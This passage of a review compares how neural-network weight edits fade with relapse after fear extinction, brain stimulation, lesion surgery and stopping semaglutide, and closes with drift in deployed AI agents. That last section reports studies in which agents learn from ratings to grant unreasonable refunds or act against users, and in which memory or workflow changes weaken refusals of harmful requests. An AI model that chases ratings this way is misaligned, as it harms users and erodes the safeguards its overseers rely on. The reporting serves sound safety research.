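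Bouton proposes that extinction adds a second memory, so the tone comes to mean both danger and safety. The surroundings then determine which meaning the animal retrieves, much as people understand the shout "Fire!" differently in a cinema and at a shooting range. He treats the passage of time as another change of surroundings. A brief cue from the extinction sessions, presented just before the test, reduces both spontaneous recovery and renewal. This supports his view because a reminder could help only if the animal had already learned that the tone can mean safety.

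Slow relearning does not prove that the first memory is gone. After many extinction trials, rats can relearn a fear more slowly than they first learned it, even when other tests show that the original memory has survived. Moving the rats to a different chamber sped up relearning, so part of the delay came from a safety memory triggered by the original chamber. The grammar-trained network also relearned some suppressed rules slowly while still representing them.

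In *counterconditioning*, a tone that once predicted a shock comes to predict food instead, and the animal's fear gives way to a response to food. New shocks can bring back the fear, as they can after extinction. Counterconditioning is closer than simple extinction to an edit that gives an agent a new goal, and the fear's return suggests that good performance on the new goal is weak evidence that the old one is gone.

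Occasional rewards can make extinction more resistant to relapse. When Bouton's group paired one in eight extinction trials with food, the animals' responses declined less than they did without any food. But the responses also returned more slowly once regular pairings resumed, because the animals had learned that a single reward did not mean more would follow.

Preventing one kind of relapse does not necessarily prevent the others. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* (2022) cites experiments in which damage to the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres, abolished reinstatement but left spontaneous recovery and renewal intact. Damage to the hippocampus abolished renewal but left reinstatement intact.

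### Resetting connections after cocaine

If extinction leaves the old memory in place, a treatment that changes the connections storing that memory might last longer. Such a treatment would resemble a weight edit more closely than a lesion does, because it alters the strength of existing connections instead of destroying tissue.

Repeated doses of cocaine make a mouse more active each time, an effect called *locomotor sensitization*. In 2012, Pascoli and colleagues linked it to stronger connections from the cortex to neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor in the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in motivation. They used light stimulation to weaken these connections, and this reversed the sensitization, according to *Cell-Type-Specific Adaptions in Striatal Medium-Sized Spiny Neurons* (2021).

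Later work from the same laboratory used mice that had learned to take cocaine themselves. Resetting the inputs from the cortex affected how the mice sought the drug, whereas resetting those from the hippocampus affected how vigorously they responded for it. A drug habit can therefore depend on several sets of connections, and resetting one may leave part of the behaviour in place.

Light stimulation works only on neurons that researchers have made sensitive to light, so Creed and colleagues developed an electrical version in 2015. *Proceedings of the Sixth Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (2019) says that they combined stimulation at 12 pulses per second with a drug that blocks D1 receptors. *Erasing “bad memories”* (2025) reports that this also abolished sensitization to cocaine. Ordinary stimulation of the nucleus accumbens can suppress drug seeking too, but its effects are transient,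 and in some experiments animals took more of a substance afterwards.

These results support the idea that a specific change in connections causes the behaviour and that reversing the change removes it. They do not show that the effect lasts for months. The mouse can still strengthen the same connections, so more cocaine might undo the treatment, just as further training on an old task can undo a weight edit.

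The effect may not extend to every animal either. Swinford-Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2023), in *Low frequency deep brain stimulation of nucleus accumbens shell neuronal subpopulations*, tested whether low-frequency stimulation would stop rats from seeking cocaine again after a priming dose. Light stimulation of neurons with either D1 or D2 receptors reduced drug seeking in males but not in females. In brain slices from rats that had never received cocaine, electrical stimulation at 12 pulses per second strengthened connections. The effect of a given frequency can thus depend on the animal's history and on any drug given with the stimulation.

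### Nets that protect a memory

Extinction can remove a fear more completely in young animals than in adults. In rats less than about three weeks old, it seems to erase the fear, so the fear does not return. As the brain matures, meshes of proteins and sugars called *perineuronal nets* form around many neurons, and fear memories become harder to erase.

In 2009, Gogolla and colleagues tested whether the nets cause this change by injecting adult mice with an enzyme that breaks down the nets in the amygdala, an area important for fear. *Perineuronal Nets in the CNS* (2024) reports that extinction then worked much as it does in young animals if the mice had received the enzyme before they learned the fear, but not if they received it between fear training and extinction. *Substance P and pain chronicity* (2018) likewise says that the treatment made it possible to erase fears learned afterwards.

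The timing limits the result's relevance to treatment, because patients usually arrive with a fear they have already learned, and the perineuronal nets seem to affect how the brain first stores a fear. Gradient routing has the same limitation, because developers have to apply it while the neural network is learning.

*Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1* (2023) reached a similar conclusion without the enzyme, finding that fear memories could be erased in mice whose nets were disrupted by a missing gene. Here too, the nets were abnormal before fear training began.

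### What counts as lasting

Researchers may call an effect permanent after less than two weeks. *Pancreatic polypeptide and its central Y4 receptors* (2016) reports "permanent suppression of fear" in mice that received a modified hormone before their first extinction session. The researchers tested for spontaneous recovery and renewal ten and eleven days after that session. The treated mice froze less than the others in both tests, but eleven days is too short to show that the effect was permanent.

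*A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* (2020) followed mice for longer. The mice had learned a fear 30 days before treatment. Some then explored an unfamiliar open space for five minutes, and two hours later had an extinction session that began with a reminder of the fear. These mice showed no spontaneous recovery a month later, which is the period "persistent" refers to in the title, and other tests found neither renewal nor reinstatement. The spontaneous-recovery test had only nine or ten mice in each group.

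A month without relapse is encouraging, especially since Quirk's rats regained their fear within two weeks. But the birds in Torok and colleagues' experiment took about two months to recover their song, so a brain can still be adapting after a one-month study ends. Because the mechanisms are different, the birds' recovery time does not predict when a fear would return.

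## Patients after brain stimulation and brain surgery

Surgeons treat some movement disorders, and less often psychiatric ones, with deep brain stimulation (DBS). They place electrodes in the brain and run wires under the skin to a pulse generator in the chest. The generator can run for years, and a doctor can adjust it or switch it off without another operation. DBS is therefore a good way to look for tolerance in people.

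The best-documented case is essential tremor, which makes a person's hands shake when they use them. It affects movement rather than motivation, but doctors can score it repeatedly with the stimulator on and off. They usually stimulate the ventral intermediate nucleus (VIM), a part of the thalamus that links the cerebellum to the motor cortex.

### Fading benefit in tremor patients

In 1996, Benabid and colleagues described a problem they called tolerance in a series of 80 patients with Parkinson's disease and 20 with essential tremor. Doctors had to keep raising the stimulation until side effects ruled out any further increase, as Peters and Tisch (2021) recount in *Habituation After Deep Brain Stimulation in Tremor Syndromes*. Most researchers now call this habituation.

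Estimates of how often patients with essential tremor habituate to deep brain stimulation vary widely. *Management of essential tremor deep brain stimulation-induced side effects* (Martinez-Nunez, Sarmento and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found habituation in 73 percent of patients after a mean of 56 months, and another in which the benefit lasted for up to 13 years.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. The 73 percent comes from telephone interviews with 45 patients by Shih and colleagues, as reported in *The role of the motor thalamus in deep brain stimulation* (Neudorfer, Kultas-Ilinsky and colleagues, 2024). It counts everyone who had noticed less benefit at some point, for any reason. The 13-year result comes from Tsuboi and colleagues. In their patients with essential tremor, switching on the device reduced tremor by 50 percent at six months and by 34 percent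 after six years or more, so the treatment lost about a third of its effect but still helped.

Other long studies also found a decline. In the longest, which followed patients for up to 18 years, the benefit fell from 66 percent in the first year to 48 percent at the end. Paschen and colleagues followed 20 patients and found a larger drop, from 50 percent at three years to 15 percent at ten.

### Separating tolerance from disease progression

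Essential tremor usually gets worse with age, so a patient can shake more each year even if the stimulation works as well as before. Researchers try to distinguish worsening tremor from a weakening effect of stimulation by testing patients with the device on and off, then repeating both tests years later.

Suppose a patient's tremor score one year after surgery is 40 with the device off and 20 with it on. If the scores six years later are 50 and 30, both have worsened by 10 points. The device still removes 20 points, so the disease explains the decline. If the later scores are 40 and 30, the disease has not changed but the device removes only 10 points, as would happen with tolerance.

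Peters and Tisch found seven long-term studies of essential tremor that allow this comparison, by groups led by Rehncrona, Sydow, Blomstedt, Favilla, Fytagoridis, Cury and Tsuboi. The table shows the difference between stimulation off and on, in percent.

| Research group | First test | Last test | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehncrona | 49 (2 years) | 47 (6–7 years) | 4% |
| Sydow | 45.6 (1 year) | 46.3 (6 years) | None |
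| Blomstedt | 52 (13 months) | 30 (86 months) | 42% |
| Favilla, one side of the brain | 27 (6 months) | 26 (36 months) | 4% |
| Favilla, both sides | 63 (6 months) | 37 (36 months) | 41% |
| Fytagoridis | 54.5 (1 year) | 51.4 (3–5 years) | 6% |
| Cury | 66 (1 year) | 48 (over 10 years) | 27% |
| Tsuboi | 50 (6 months) | 34 (6 years or more) | 32% |

Measuring the device's effect as a percentage of the tremor can exaggerate tolerance. In the first example above, the device removed 20 points on both occasions, but the percentage fell from 50 to 40. A worsening disease can therefore make the device seem to have lost a fifth of its effect even when no tolerance has developed.

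Other problems hide tolerance. In five of the seven studies, 24 to 59 percent of the patients dropped out or were missing from the analysis, and the dropouts often included people with worsening tremor or unacceptable side effects. Switching off the device can also cause *rebound*, in which the tremor is temporarily worse than before surgery. This raises the "off" score and makes the stimulation look more effective than it is. The tremor tends to level off after 30 to 60 minutes, but the wait before the test ranged from half an hour to a whole night. Rehncrona's group waited four hours at the first test and one hour at the last.

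Surgery itself can reduce tremor for a while, because inserting an electrode damages a little of the target. In a large American trial, tremor on the treated side was 21 percent below its level before surgery even with the device off. Neudorfer and colleagues attribute this reduction mostly to the damage. As the surgical effect fades, tremor with the device off increases, and researchers may mistake this for disease progression. Peters and Tisch suspect that this happened in the study by Paschen and colleagues, who attributed only 13 percent of the worsening to habituation.

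The effects of a poorly placed electrode can also be mistaken for tolerance. Results often suffer if the electrode lies more than two or three millimetres from the target. The patient may improve at first because of the surgical damage or a placebo effect, then get worse as these effects wear off. An early on/off test would show that the stimulation had never done much, and a scan would show why. Only one of the seven groups checked electrode placement. A placebo effect is easier to exclude if neither the patient nor the person scoring the tremor knows whether the device is on.

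### Untreated patients and ten-week trials

Patients without implants show how fast the disease progresses on its own. Favilla and colleagues found that tremor worsened about as much in 28 patients who had DBS as in 21 who did not, and concluded that disease progression was the most likely explanation. Martinez-Nunez and colleagues consider this a strong argument, but Peters and Tisch point out that patients with electrodes on both sides lost 41 percent of the on/off difference. Both observations can be right if the untreated patients' disease progressed faster, or if the groups were too small to reveal a modest amount of tolerance.

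*Loss of long‐term benefit from VIM‐DBS in essential tremor* pools several studies and counts a loss of benefit as tolerance only if it was significantly larger than disease progression. By this standard, patients developed tolerance in hand function and daily activities but not in total tremor or motor scores. The result for the total tremor score was close to significance (p = 0.059) and came from only two studies, so it is weak evidence against tolerance.

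In shorter trials, disease progression is unlikely to explain a relapse, because essential tremor progresses little in a few weeks. Barbe and colleagues adjusted the stimulators of patients with essential tremor to the best settings they could find. The tremor improved at once, but the gain had disappeared after ten weeks. Of the 21 patients, 16 completed the follow-up, and two of the others left because their tremor had become unacceptable. Some of the first improvement may have been a placebo effect of the new settings.

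In the randomised trial *Deep brain stimulation for arm tremor*, 9 of 41 patients improved further between six and twelve months after surgery, 19 stayed the same and 13 got worse. Doctors had moved the stimulation to a different part of the electrode in many of these patients. But in one group of 22, where they did so only once, 8 patients still got worse and 2 improved.

If the brain adapts to one pattern of stimulation, changing the pattern should help. In one study, patients who alternated weekly between two equally effective settings had lost less benefit after 12 weeks than patients who kept the same setting. In another, daily alternation had no advantage after 10 weeks. Some patients also regain part of the effect after several days without stimulation, which disease progression alone would not explain, though the gain seldom lasts. Many doctors advise patients to switch off the device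 at night to prevent tolerance, but no controlled study has confirmed that this works.

Too much stimulation can cause another kind of decline. When doctors raise the current to restore the benefit, tremor often improves briefly and then returns. Strong stimulation can disturb the cerebellum's connections, causing clumsiness, slurred speech and a new kind of tremor. These symptoms tend to clear within about three days of switching the stimulator off, so they are a side effect rather than tolerance.

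Peters and Tisch conclude that habituation is real and that both it and disease progression make the benefit fade. The short trials and the recovery after a pause support this conclusion, although nobody can yet say how much each contributes to a typical patient's decline. Tolerance seems to depend on which circuit is stimulated. According to Neudorfer and colleagues, nobody has described it in Parkinson's patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus, two other common targets. In dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, the brain's adaptation helps the treatment, and stimulation of the globus pallidus often takes weeks or months to reach its full effect at similar settings.

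Opponent-process theory and homeostatic regulation both predict an overshoot when an intervention stops, and rebound tremor fits that prediction. But Peters and Tisch found no clear association between rebound and habituation, so the two may have different causes.

### Switching off stimulation for psychiatric conditions

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is closer to a disorder of goals, because patients feel driven to wash, check or count even when they want to stop. Doctors measure its severity on the Yale-Brown scale, which runs from 0 to 40. Stimulators in these patients sometimes run out of power unexpectedly, which lets doctors see what happens when treatment ends.

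*Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man whose rechargeable stimulator gave him a life he had not had for more than 15 years. He had begun to exercise, volunteer at his church and date, and he later married. Despite these new experiences, when he forgot his charger on a four-day trip and the battery ran out, all his symptoms returned to their full level over about 24 hours, including severe OCD, depression and suicidal thoughts.

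Another patient, by contrast, stayed well after stimulation stopped. In *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient*, a man's score fell from 22 to 3 within three months of starting stimulation. At a routine check several months later, his score was still 3, but his psychiatrist discovered that the battery was empty. It had been empty for a long time, though nobody could determine how long. The patient had not known, so he had no reason to expect a relapse. Stimulation may have changed his brain in a lasting way, or he may have recovered for some other reason, and it is impossible to tell which without a comparison patient.

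Planned interruptions of stimulation are more informative than accidental ones. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* included a month in which the device was off without patients or assessors knowing. Both patients who had responded fully got worse during that month, with more disordered eating, depression and anxiety, and improved again when stimulation resumed. *A Longitudinal Magnetoencephalographic Study of the Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation*, on the same patients, reports that obsessive symptoms and loss of pleasure also returned temporarily in two of the three patients classed as responders. The other four patients in the trial had not responded by this measure, so the evidence that symptoms return when stimulation stops comes from very few people.

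Depression may return more slowly. *Whole brain network effects of subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation* describes patients whose mood improved when surgeons tested the electrodes during the operation. The improvement faded over the following month, while the device was off. Some of it may have been a general effect of having surgery. If not, brief stimulation can have an effect that outlasts it by weeks, unlike steering in a frozen network.

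These conditions show less sign of tolerance than tremor does. *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb* followed patients with depression for a year after doctors finished adjusting their stimulators. The two clinician-rated depression scores did not change over the year, and the patients' own ratings improved slightly, from 38.8 to 35.0. Only 8 of the 25 people who had surgery were responders at the end, and the group average could hide a relapse in one or two of them.

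Benefit can also take a long time to appear. In *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, six of nine patients reached remission at some point during follow-up, which averaged 54.8 months. Excluding one very slow case, patients who responded took an average of 14.6 months to do so. Doctors may have spent some of that time finding good settings, but those settings should have worked quickly if stimulation only blocked a symptom while it was on. Patients could improve slowly yet relapse quickly if they gradually learn new habits that hold only while stimulation keeps the old urge weak.

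### Stimulation for addiction

Addiction is a stricter test because the old goal is easy to define and patients can encounter its reward again at any time. *A systematic review of deep brain stimulation for substance use disorders* (Zammit Dimech et al., 2024) covered 26 studies with 71 patients, most of whom had electrodes in or near the nucleus accumbens. In this review, partial relapse meant that a patient used the substance again but was still better off than before surgery.

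| Substance | Patients | Abstinent | Partial relapse | Full relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 33 | 3 | 26 | 4 |
| Opioids | 22 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Nicotine | 11 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Methamphetamine | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 71 | 19 | 35 | 17 |

Almost three-quarters of the patients relapsed at least partly. The true share may be higher, because follow-up ranged from 105 days to eight years, and patients with a short follow-up had little time to relapse. Most of the studies also described a single patient, and doctors are more likely to publish such cases when the treatment succeeds.

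Some patients relapsed because their stimulation had stopped working or had never been properly in place. A man who relapsed six months after surgery for methamphetamine addiction turned out to have one electrode outside the nucleus accumbens. Another man, treated for heroin addiction, began drinking heavily almost two years after surgery. He later needed a new stimulator battery, and his mood improved once he had it. These cases are weak evidence about whether the brain can counteract stimulation that is working.

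A third case is less clear. A patient stayed away from alcohol for 16 months, then relapsed, and a scan showed that both electrodes had moved. One summary in the review attributes his relapse to this movement, but another says the electrodes moved at 30 months, more than a year after he started drinking again. If that date is right, the movement cannot have caused the relapse.

Other patients switched to a different drug. Two people treated for heroin addiction stayed off heroin apart from one early episode, but both took amphetamines, to control their weight or because they were bored. Their treatment would have counted as a success if only heroin use had been measured.

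Craving and use did not always fall together. One woman with an alcohol addiction said she now drank out of habit, though a third less than before. A man in the same study craved alcohol less but remained severely depressed and relapsed repeatedly. Another patient reported less craving for heroin but died of an overdose about 100 days after surgery. Stimulation may have reduced craving in some of these people without changing their habits, low mood or familiar surroundings. Patients may also have told their doctors what they thought the doctors wanted to hear.

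The only randomised trial with a control group enrolled 12 of a planned 30 men with severe alcohol addiction. For the first six months, some received stimulation and the rest did not. Everyone then received it for another year. During the first phase, the stimulated men went 70.5 days on average before their first drink, compared with 29.7 days for the others, but with so few patients the difference was not statistically significant.

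*Rewiring reward in addiction* (Levin-Carrion, Riestra and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results from the same trial. The share of days without alcohol rose from 27.6 percent to 56.0 percent at six months and 74.2 percent at 18 months, and early stimulation did better on this measure in the blinded phase (p = 0.048). Tolerance would have made the benefit shrink over time, but it grew over the 18 months. However, everyone knew the device was on for the last 12 of those months, and the men may have improved for other reasons.

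### Lesions for obsessive-compulsive disorder

Lesion surgery, unlike brain stimulation, does not depend on a battery. In a capsulotomy, surgeons destroy some of the fibres that connect the frontal cortex with deeper areas, usually in patients with OCD whom drugs and therapy have not helped. In a cingulotomy, they damage a bundle of fibres beneath the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each half of the brain.

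About half of capsulotomy patients are still better many years later. *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a study of 25 patients in which 48 percent were responders after an average of 10.9 years. *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders* cites an older series of 22 patients that found a benefit in 47 percent of cases at a median of 8.4 years. In *Radiofrequency Lesioning for Movement and Psychiatric Disorders*, all six patients were in remission at their last follow-up, at least 32 months after surgery. Four of them had a capsulotomy and two had lesions of the nucleus accumbens.

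These figures are response rates, which don't show how many patients relapsed. A response rate of 48 percent after a decade could mean that about half the patients improved and stayed better, or that most improved and many later relapsed. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same patients from the first months and report how many early responders were still well.

Benefit usually takes time to develop after a lesion. *Surgical treatment of obsessive compulsive disorders* reports that cingulotomy takes three to six months to begin helping. The surgery cuts the fibres immediately, so the improvement must depend on later changes. Perhaps the remaining circuit slowly reorganises, or the patient gradually unlearns old rituals. About 30 to 45 percent of cingulotomy patients respond by objective scales, and 60 to 70 percent by subjective ones.

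When a first lesion does too little, surgeons sometimes make a larger one. In *Neuropsychological outcome in refractory obsessive–compulsive disorder treated with anterior capsulotomy*, 4 of 12 patients had a second capsulotomy. The first operation had lowered their Yale-Brown scores by 11 to 17 points. The second lowered them by another four, three and one points in three patients and made no difference in the fourth. The cause of their remaining symptoms apparently lay mostly outside the fibres that the surgeons cut.

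Larger lesions also do more harm. Half of the 25 patients in the ten-year study developed apathy and had trouble with planning and self-control. In a later trial, surgeons used focused radiation to place smaller lesions lower in the same fibre bundle. The response rate was 56 percent, and only 1 of 55 patients became apathetic. The earlier side effects therefore came at least partly from damage that was not necessary for the benefit.

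### Destroying part of the nucleus accumbens

In 2000, a hospital in Xi'an, China, began treating opioid addiction by destroying part of the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain. *Neurosurgical treatment for addiction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to experiments in which such lesions made rats and monkeys seek morphine much less.

In 2003, Gao and colleagues reported on 28 patients, with a relapse rate of 8 percent within a month, 39 percent between one and six months, and 58 percent after more than six months. Four patients had temporary memory loss, and two had changes in personality. Zammit Dimech and colleagues describe the final figure as a 57.5 percent reduction in relapse, but Ma and colleagues give it as the relapse rate, which is a much worse result. A relapse rate of 58 percent is within the 50 to 70 percent that Zammit Dimech and colleagues give for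 addiction treatment in general, and the study had no control group to show whether the operation helped.

Later Chinese results look better. Levin-Carrion and colleagues report that 53.8 percent of patients were abstinent four years after ablation for heroin addiction. In a smaller study of alcohol addiction, 3 of 12 patients relapsed in an average of 16.6 months. But the long-term figures leave out many patients. One Chinese team operated on 272 people and followed 93 of them long term, and another included 18 of its 42 original patients in a later follow-up. People who have returned to heroin may be harder to find, so these abstinence rates are probably too high.

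In November 2004, journalists from China Central Television interviewed 50 patients two to eight months after the operation. Six had relapsed and 44 had not, but 42 of those 44 had also taken naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids. Ma and colleagues note that this makes it impossible to tell whether the surgery, the drug or both had kept them abstinent. Of the 44 abstinent patients, 26 had significant side effects.

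By the end of 2004, at least 1,000 people had undergone the surgery. Private hospitals advertised it and charged patients for it while it was still experimental, and some of their surgeons had little experience with such operations. Each hospital's own ethics committee approved the work, but Ma and colleagues write that some of these committees were a mere formality. In November 2004, China's Ministry of Health stopped hospitals from offering the operation as a medical service, but it still allowed supervised research and asked for studies of the patients' long-term outcomes.

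*The Perils of Ablative Stereotactic Radiosurgery for the Nucleus Accumbens*, which argues against new trials, gives a harsher account. It puts the number of patients at several thousand and describes the ministry's decision as a blanket ban. It also reports failures to obtain proper consent and severe, lasting losses of motivation, emotion and pleasure. Nobody followed most of the patients systematically, so estimates of how many suffered such harm are poor. The reported harms are plausible, however, because the nucleus accumbens helps to motivate many activities besides drug use, and a lesion that weakens the desire for heroin may weaken other desires too.

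A similar dispute ended addiction surgery at an institute in St. Petersburg, where doctors had performed cingulotomies since 1998. A former patient complained of side effects, said the operation had not cured his heroin addiction, and won a court case. Russian authorities halted the procedure in 2002 because the health ministry had never licensed it.

### Lesions compared with stimulation

Among patients treated for addiction, about 54 percent of those who had lesions were abstinent after four years, compared with 27 percent of those who had stimulation. Most of this gap disappears when only opioid addiction is compared, since 11 of the 22 opioid patients who had stimulation stayed abstinent. The follow-up times, patients and other treatments still differ. Levin-Carrion and colleagues advise against treating the two methods as versions of one therapy, and they set a higher standard of evidence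 for lesions because they are irreversible.

The benefit of stimulation depends on a working device, and in the clearest cases symptoms return within a day or a month of it stopping. A lesion needs no upkeep, but patients still relapse, much as a network can lose an edited behaviour even if the edited weights don't change.

Doctors can switch stimulation off, observe what happens and switch it on again, which separates the effect of the current from everything else that has changed in a patient's life. After a lesion, they can only compare the patient with other people or with the patient's own past. An engineer who has kept the original weights can test a weight edit as doctors test stimulation, by undoing it and reapplying it.

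### Stopping an appetite drug at random

Most on/off studies of DBS have few patients and no comparison group. A large enough *randomised withdrawal trial* solves both problems. Everyone first receives the treatment, and researchers then randomly assign patients either to continue it or to switch to a placebo. Both groups have had the same initial treatment and the same time to change in other ways, so a difference between them measures the effect of stopping.

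STEP 4 applied this design to semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite. *Once-weekly 2.4 mg Semaglutide for Weight Management in Obesity* reports that 902 adults began weekly injections, and that doctors raised the dose in steps over 16 weeks. After 20 weeks, the 803 who remained had lost an average of 10.6 percent of their weight. For the next 48 weeks, two-thirds continued with the drug and one-third received a placebo. Those who continued lost a further 7.9 percent, while those who switched to the placebo gained 6.9 percent.

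Based on these averages, a person who weighed 100 kilograms at the start would weigh about 89 after 20 weeks. By the end of the trial, their weight would fall to about 82 with the drug or rise to about 96 with the placebo. Comparing only the starting and final weights in the placebo group would show a loss of four kilograms but not the regain.

The result is clear evidence that people relapse after stopping the drug, and it shows no sign of tolerance. The weight of people who stayed on the drug levelled off in the last eight weeks but did not climb back. Both groups also had advice on diet and exercise, so that advice alone was not enough to maintain the loss. *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* attributes the regain to overeating, which returned once people stopped the drug. In the terms used for networks, the drug suppressed the drive to eat without erasing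 it.

Only people who could tolerate the full dose entered the randomised phase, as *The Impact Once-Weekly Semaglutide 2.4 mg Will Have on Clinical Practice* notes, so the results may not apply to everyone who starts the drug. When their hunger returned, patients may also have guessed that they had been switched to the placebo, which would have weakened the blinding. *Weight Regain After Liraglutide, Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Interruption* found only three independent studies good enough to measure regain after people stop taking drugs of this kind.

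A longer follow-up suggests that people may not regain all the weight. *Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide* followed people for a year after 68 weeks of treatment. They regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost but were still 5.6 percent below their starting weight. Some researchers think the regain was slowing and that the drug may have lowered the weight at which the body settles. But participants were still gaining weight when the study ended, so the results cannot show where they would have stopped.

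Doctors could use the same design for DBS by enrolling patients who had improved and switching off the device in a random half, without telling patients or assessors which half. The month without stimulation in the anorexia trial was a limited version of this design. Such a trial would need a rule for restarting treatment quickly, because the man whose battery ran out became suicidal within about a day. Surgeons cannot reverse a lesion, so a trial of lesions can only randomize patients to surgery or waiting.

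## Deployed AI systems whose weights do or do not change

Companies that run AI systems differ in whether, and how often, they let the weights change after release. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe a modern AI agent as a trained model together with the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. A weight edit can therefore lose its effect when either the weights or these other parts change.

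Most deployed systems use one or more of six arrangements. For example, a company can serve a model with frozen weights and a memory, then replace the model a year later.

| Arrangement | What changes | Who changes it | How often | What happens to a weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights behind a service | Nothing in the model | Nobody, until the next release | Never between releases | It stays and does not fade with use |
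| Frozen weights with stored memory | Text that the model receives | The system and its users | Up to after every task | It stays in the weights, but stored text can counteract it |
| Replacement by a successor model | The whole model | The developer | Every few months to every year or two | It goes out of use with the old model unless the developer makes it again |
| Fine-tuning by customers | A customer's copy, or a small set of added weights | The customer | Whenever the customer chooses | It may stop working in that customer's version |
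| Openly released weights | Any downloaded copy | Whoever holds the copy | At any time | It lasts in untouched copies, but anyone can train it away in their own |
| Continued training on live use | All the weights or some of them | The developer, guided by users' reactions | As often as every few hours | Each update can strengthen, weaken or remove it |

### Frozen weights, with and without memory

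In the simplest arrangement, a company runs a fixed model on its own computers and users send it requests. An edit keeps working as long as the company runs that version. But an outside auditor may not know when the version changes because, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, companies disclose little about how often they update their models. The auditor would have to repeat the same tests from time to time to detect a change.

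Many assistants now store memory across conversations. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, October 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, agents that keep context across projects and keep working after the user leaves, and Meta's Muse, which stores details about a user for later tasks. These features work without changing the weights, but stored text that weakens a goal edit can carry over from one conversation to the next.

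### Drift through memory

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call unintended harmful changes in a self-improving agent *misevolution*. They tested memory changes and weight changes separately.

One agent in the study used a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to solve software problems and wrote down the strategies that worked. After three rounds, the researchers gave it these notes and asked it for harmful code. It refused 54.4 percent of the requests, down from 99.4 percent before it had any notes, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The researchers compared it with an agent that had no memory, so adding text of any kind may have been enough to lower refusals.

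In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed an agent's past actions and the ratings they received. The researchers gave each history to a model along with a new request. One history led a medical assistant to offer reassurance and suggest deep breathing to a user who had been shot. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models chose the action with the best past ratings even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. Without the histories, none did so. Because the researchers wrote the histories for the experiment, the figure doesn't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

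The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten requests are too few to detect small changes, so some decline may have started earlier.

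To someone relying on a weight edit, this would look like tolerance, since the edit loses its effect while the weights stay the same. The operator can check by running the model with an empty memory. If the edited behaviour comes back, the stored text caused the change, and deleting that text should fix it. Finding the text to delete is harder when an agent has condensed many experiences into general advice, because the problem may not come from any single entry.

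Telling the model to be careful with its memories is less effective. When Shao and colleagues instructed the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, recovering little more than a quarter of the earlier drop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that safety reminders give only superficial protection against such shifts. It also reports that agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

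Changes to the program around a model can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used an automated search to improve a procedure for coding tasks in which the model initially answered once. The resulting procedure generated three answers and combined or chose between them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, with no change to the weights. If the three attempts were independent and the last step always avoided refusals when another answer was available, the rate would fall to 0.363³, or 4.8 percent. Attempts at the same request are not independent, but the calculation shows how the effect of an edit that works in only some answers can almost disappear when a program picks among several.

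### Drift through weights

To study changes in the weights, Shao and colleagues used a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. They trained two models with 7 billion weights for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, much as it does over rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

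According to Huang and colleagues' equation, a model trained on a faithful sample of its own answers should stay as it is. Absolute Zero is consistent with this because it rewards answers that solve the problem, so the training favours some of the model's answers over others.

The damage was also hard to repair. A short round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. An operator can look for a harmful entry in a system's memory, but a harmful pattern in the weights has no separate entry to delete. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to remove such patterns reliably.

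### Successors, customers and downloaded copies

Even an edit that never fades stops being used when its model is retired. The forum essay *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior* puts the median time in service for OpenAI and Anthropic models at about a year and a half, and reports that both companies have recently been retiring models much faster.

If the developer trains the successor from random weights, it will not contain the edit, and the developer cannot reuse the numbers that specified the edit in the old model. Channel 55 of the maze-solving network carried the position of the cheese, but channel 55 of a separately trained network might carry something else. The developer has to repeat the whole procedure that produced the edit, including the search for the right components. If the successor instead starts from the edited weights, the edit may survive,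 but it faces the same risks as in any other fine-tuning.

According to Transformer, Google lets customers fine-tune its Gemini models with LoRA, which gives each customer a separate set of added weights. LoRA training has disabled some factual edits without altering the edited weights, so an edit to the shared weights could work for one customer and fail for another. Testing the shared model would not reveal such failures, so Google would have to test every customer's version. It could restore the edited behaviour in any version by removing the added weights.

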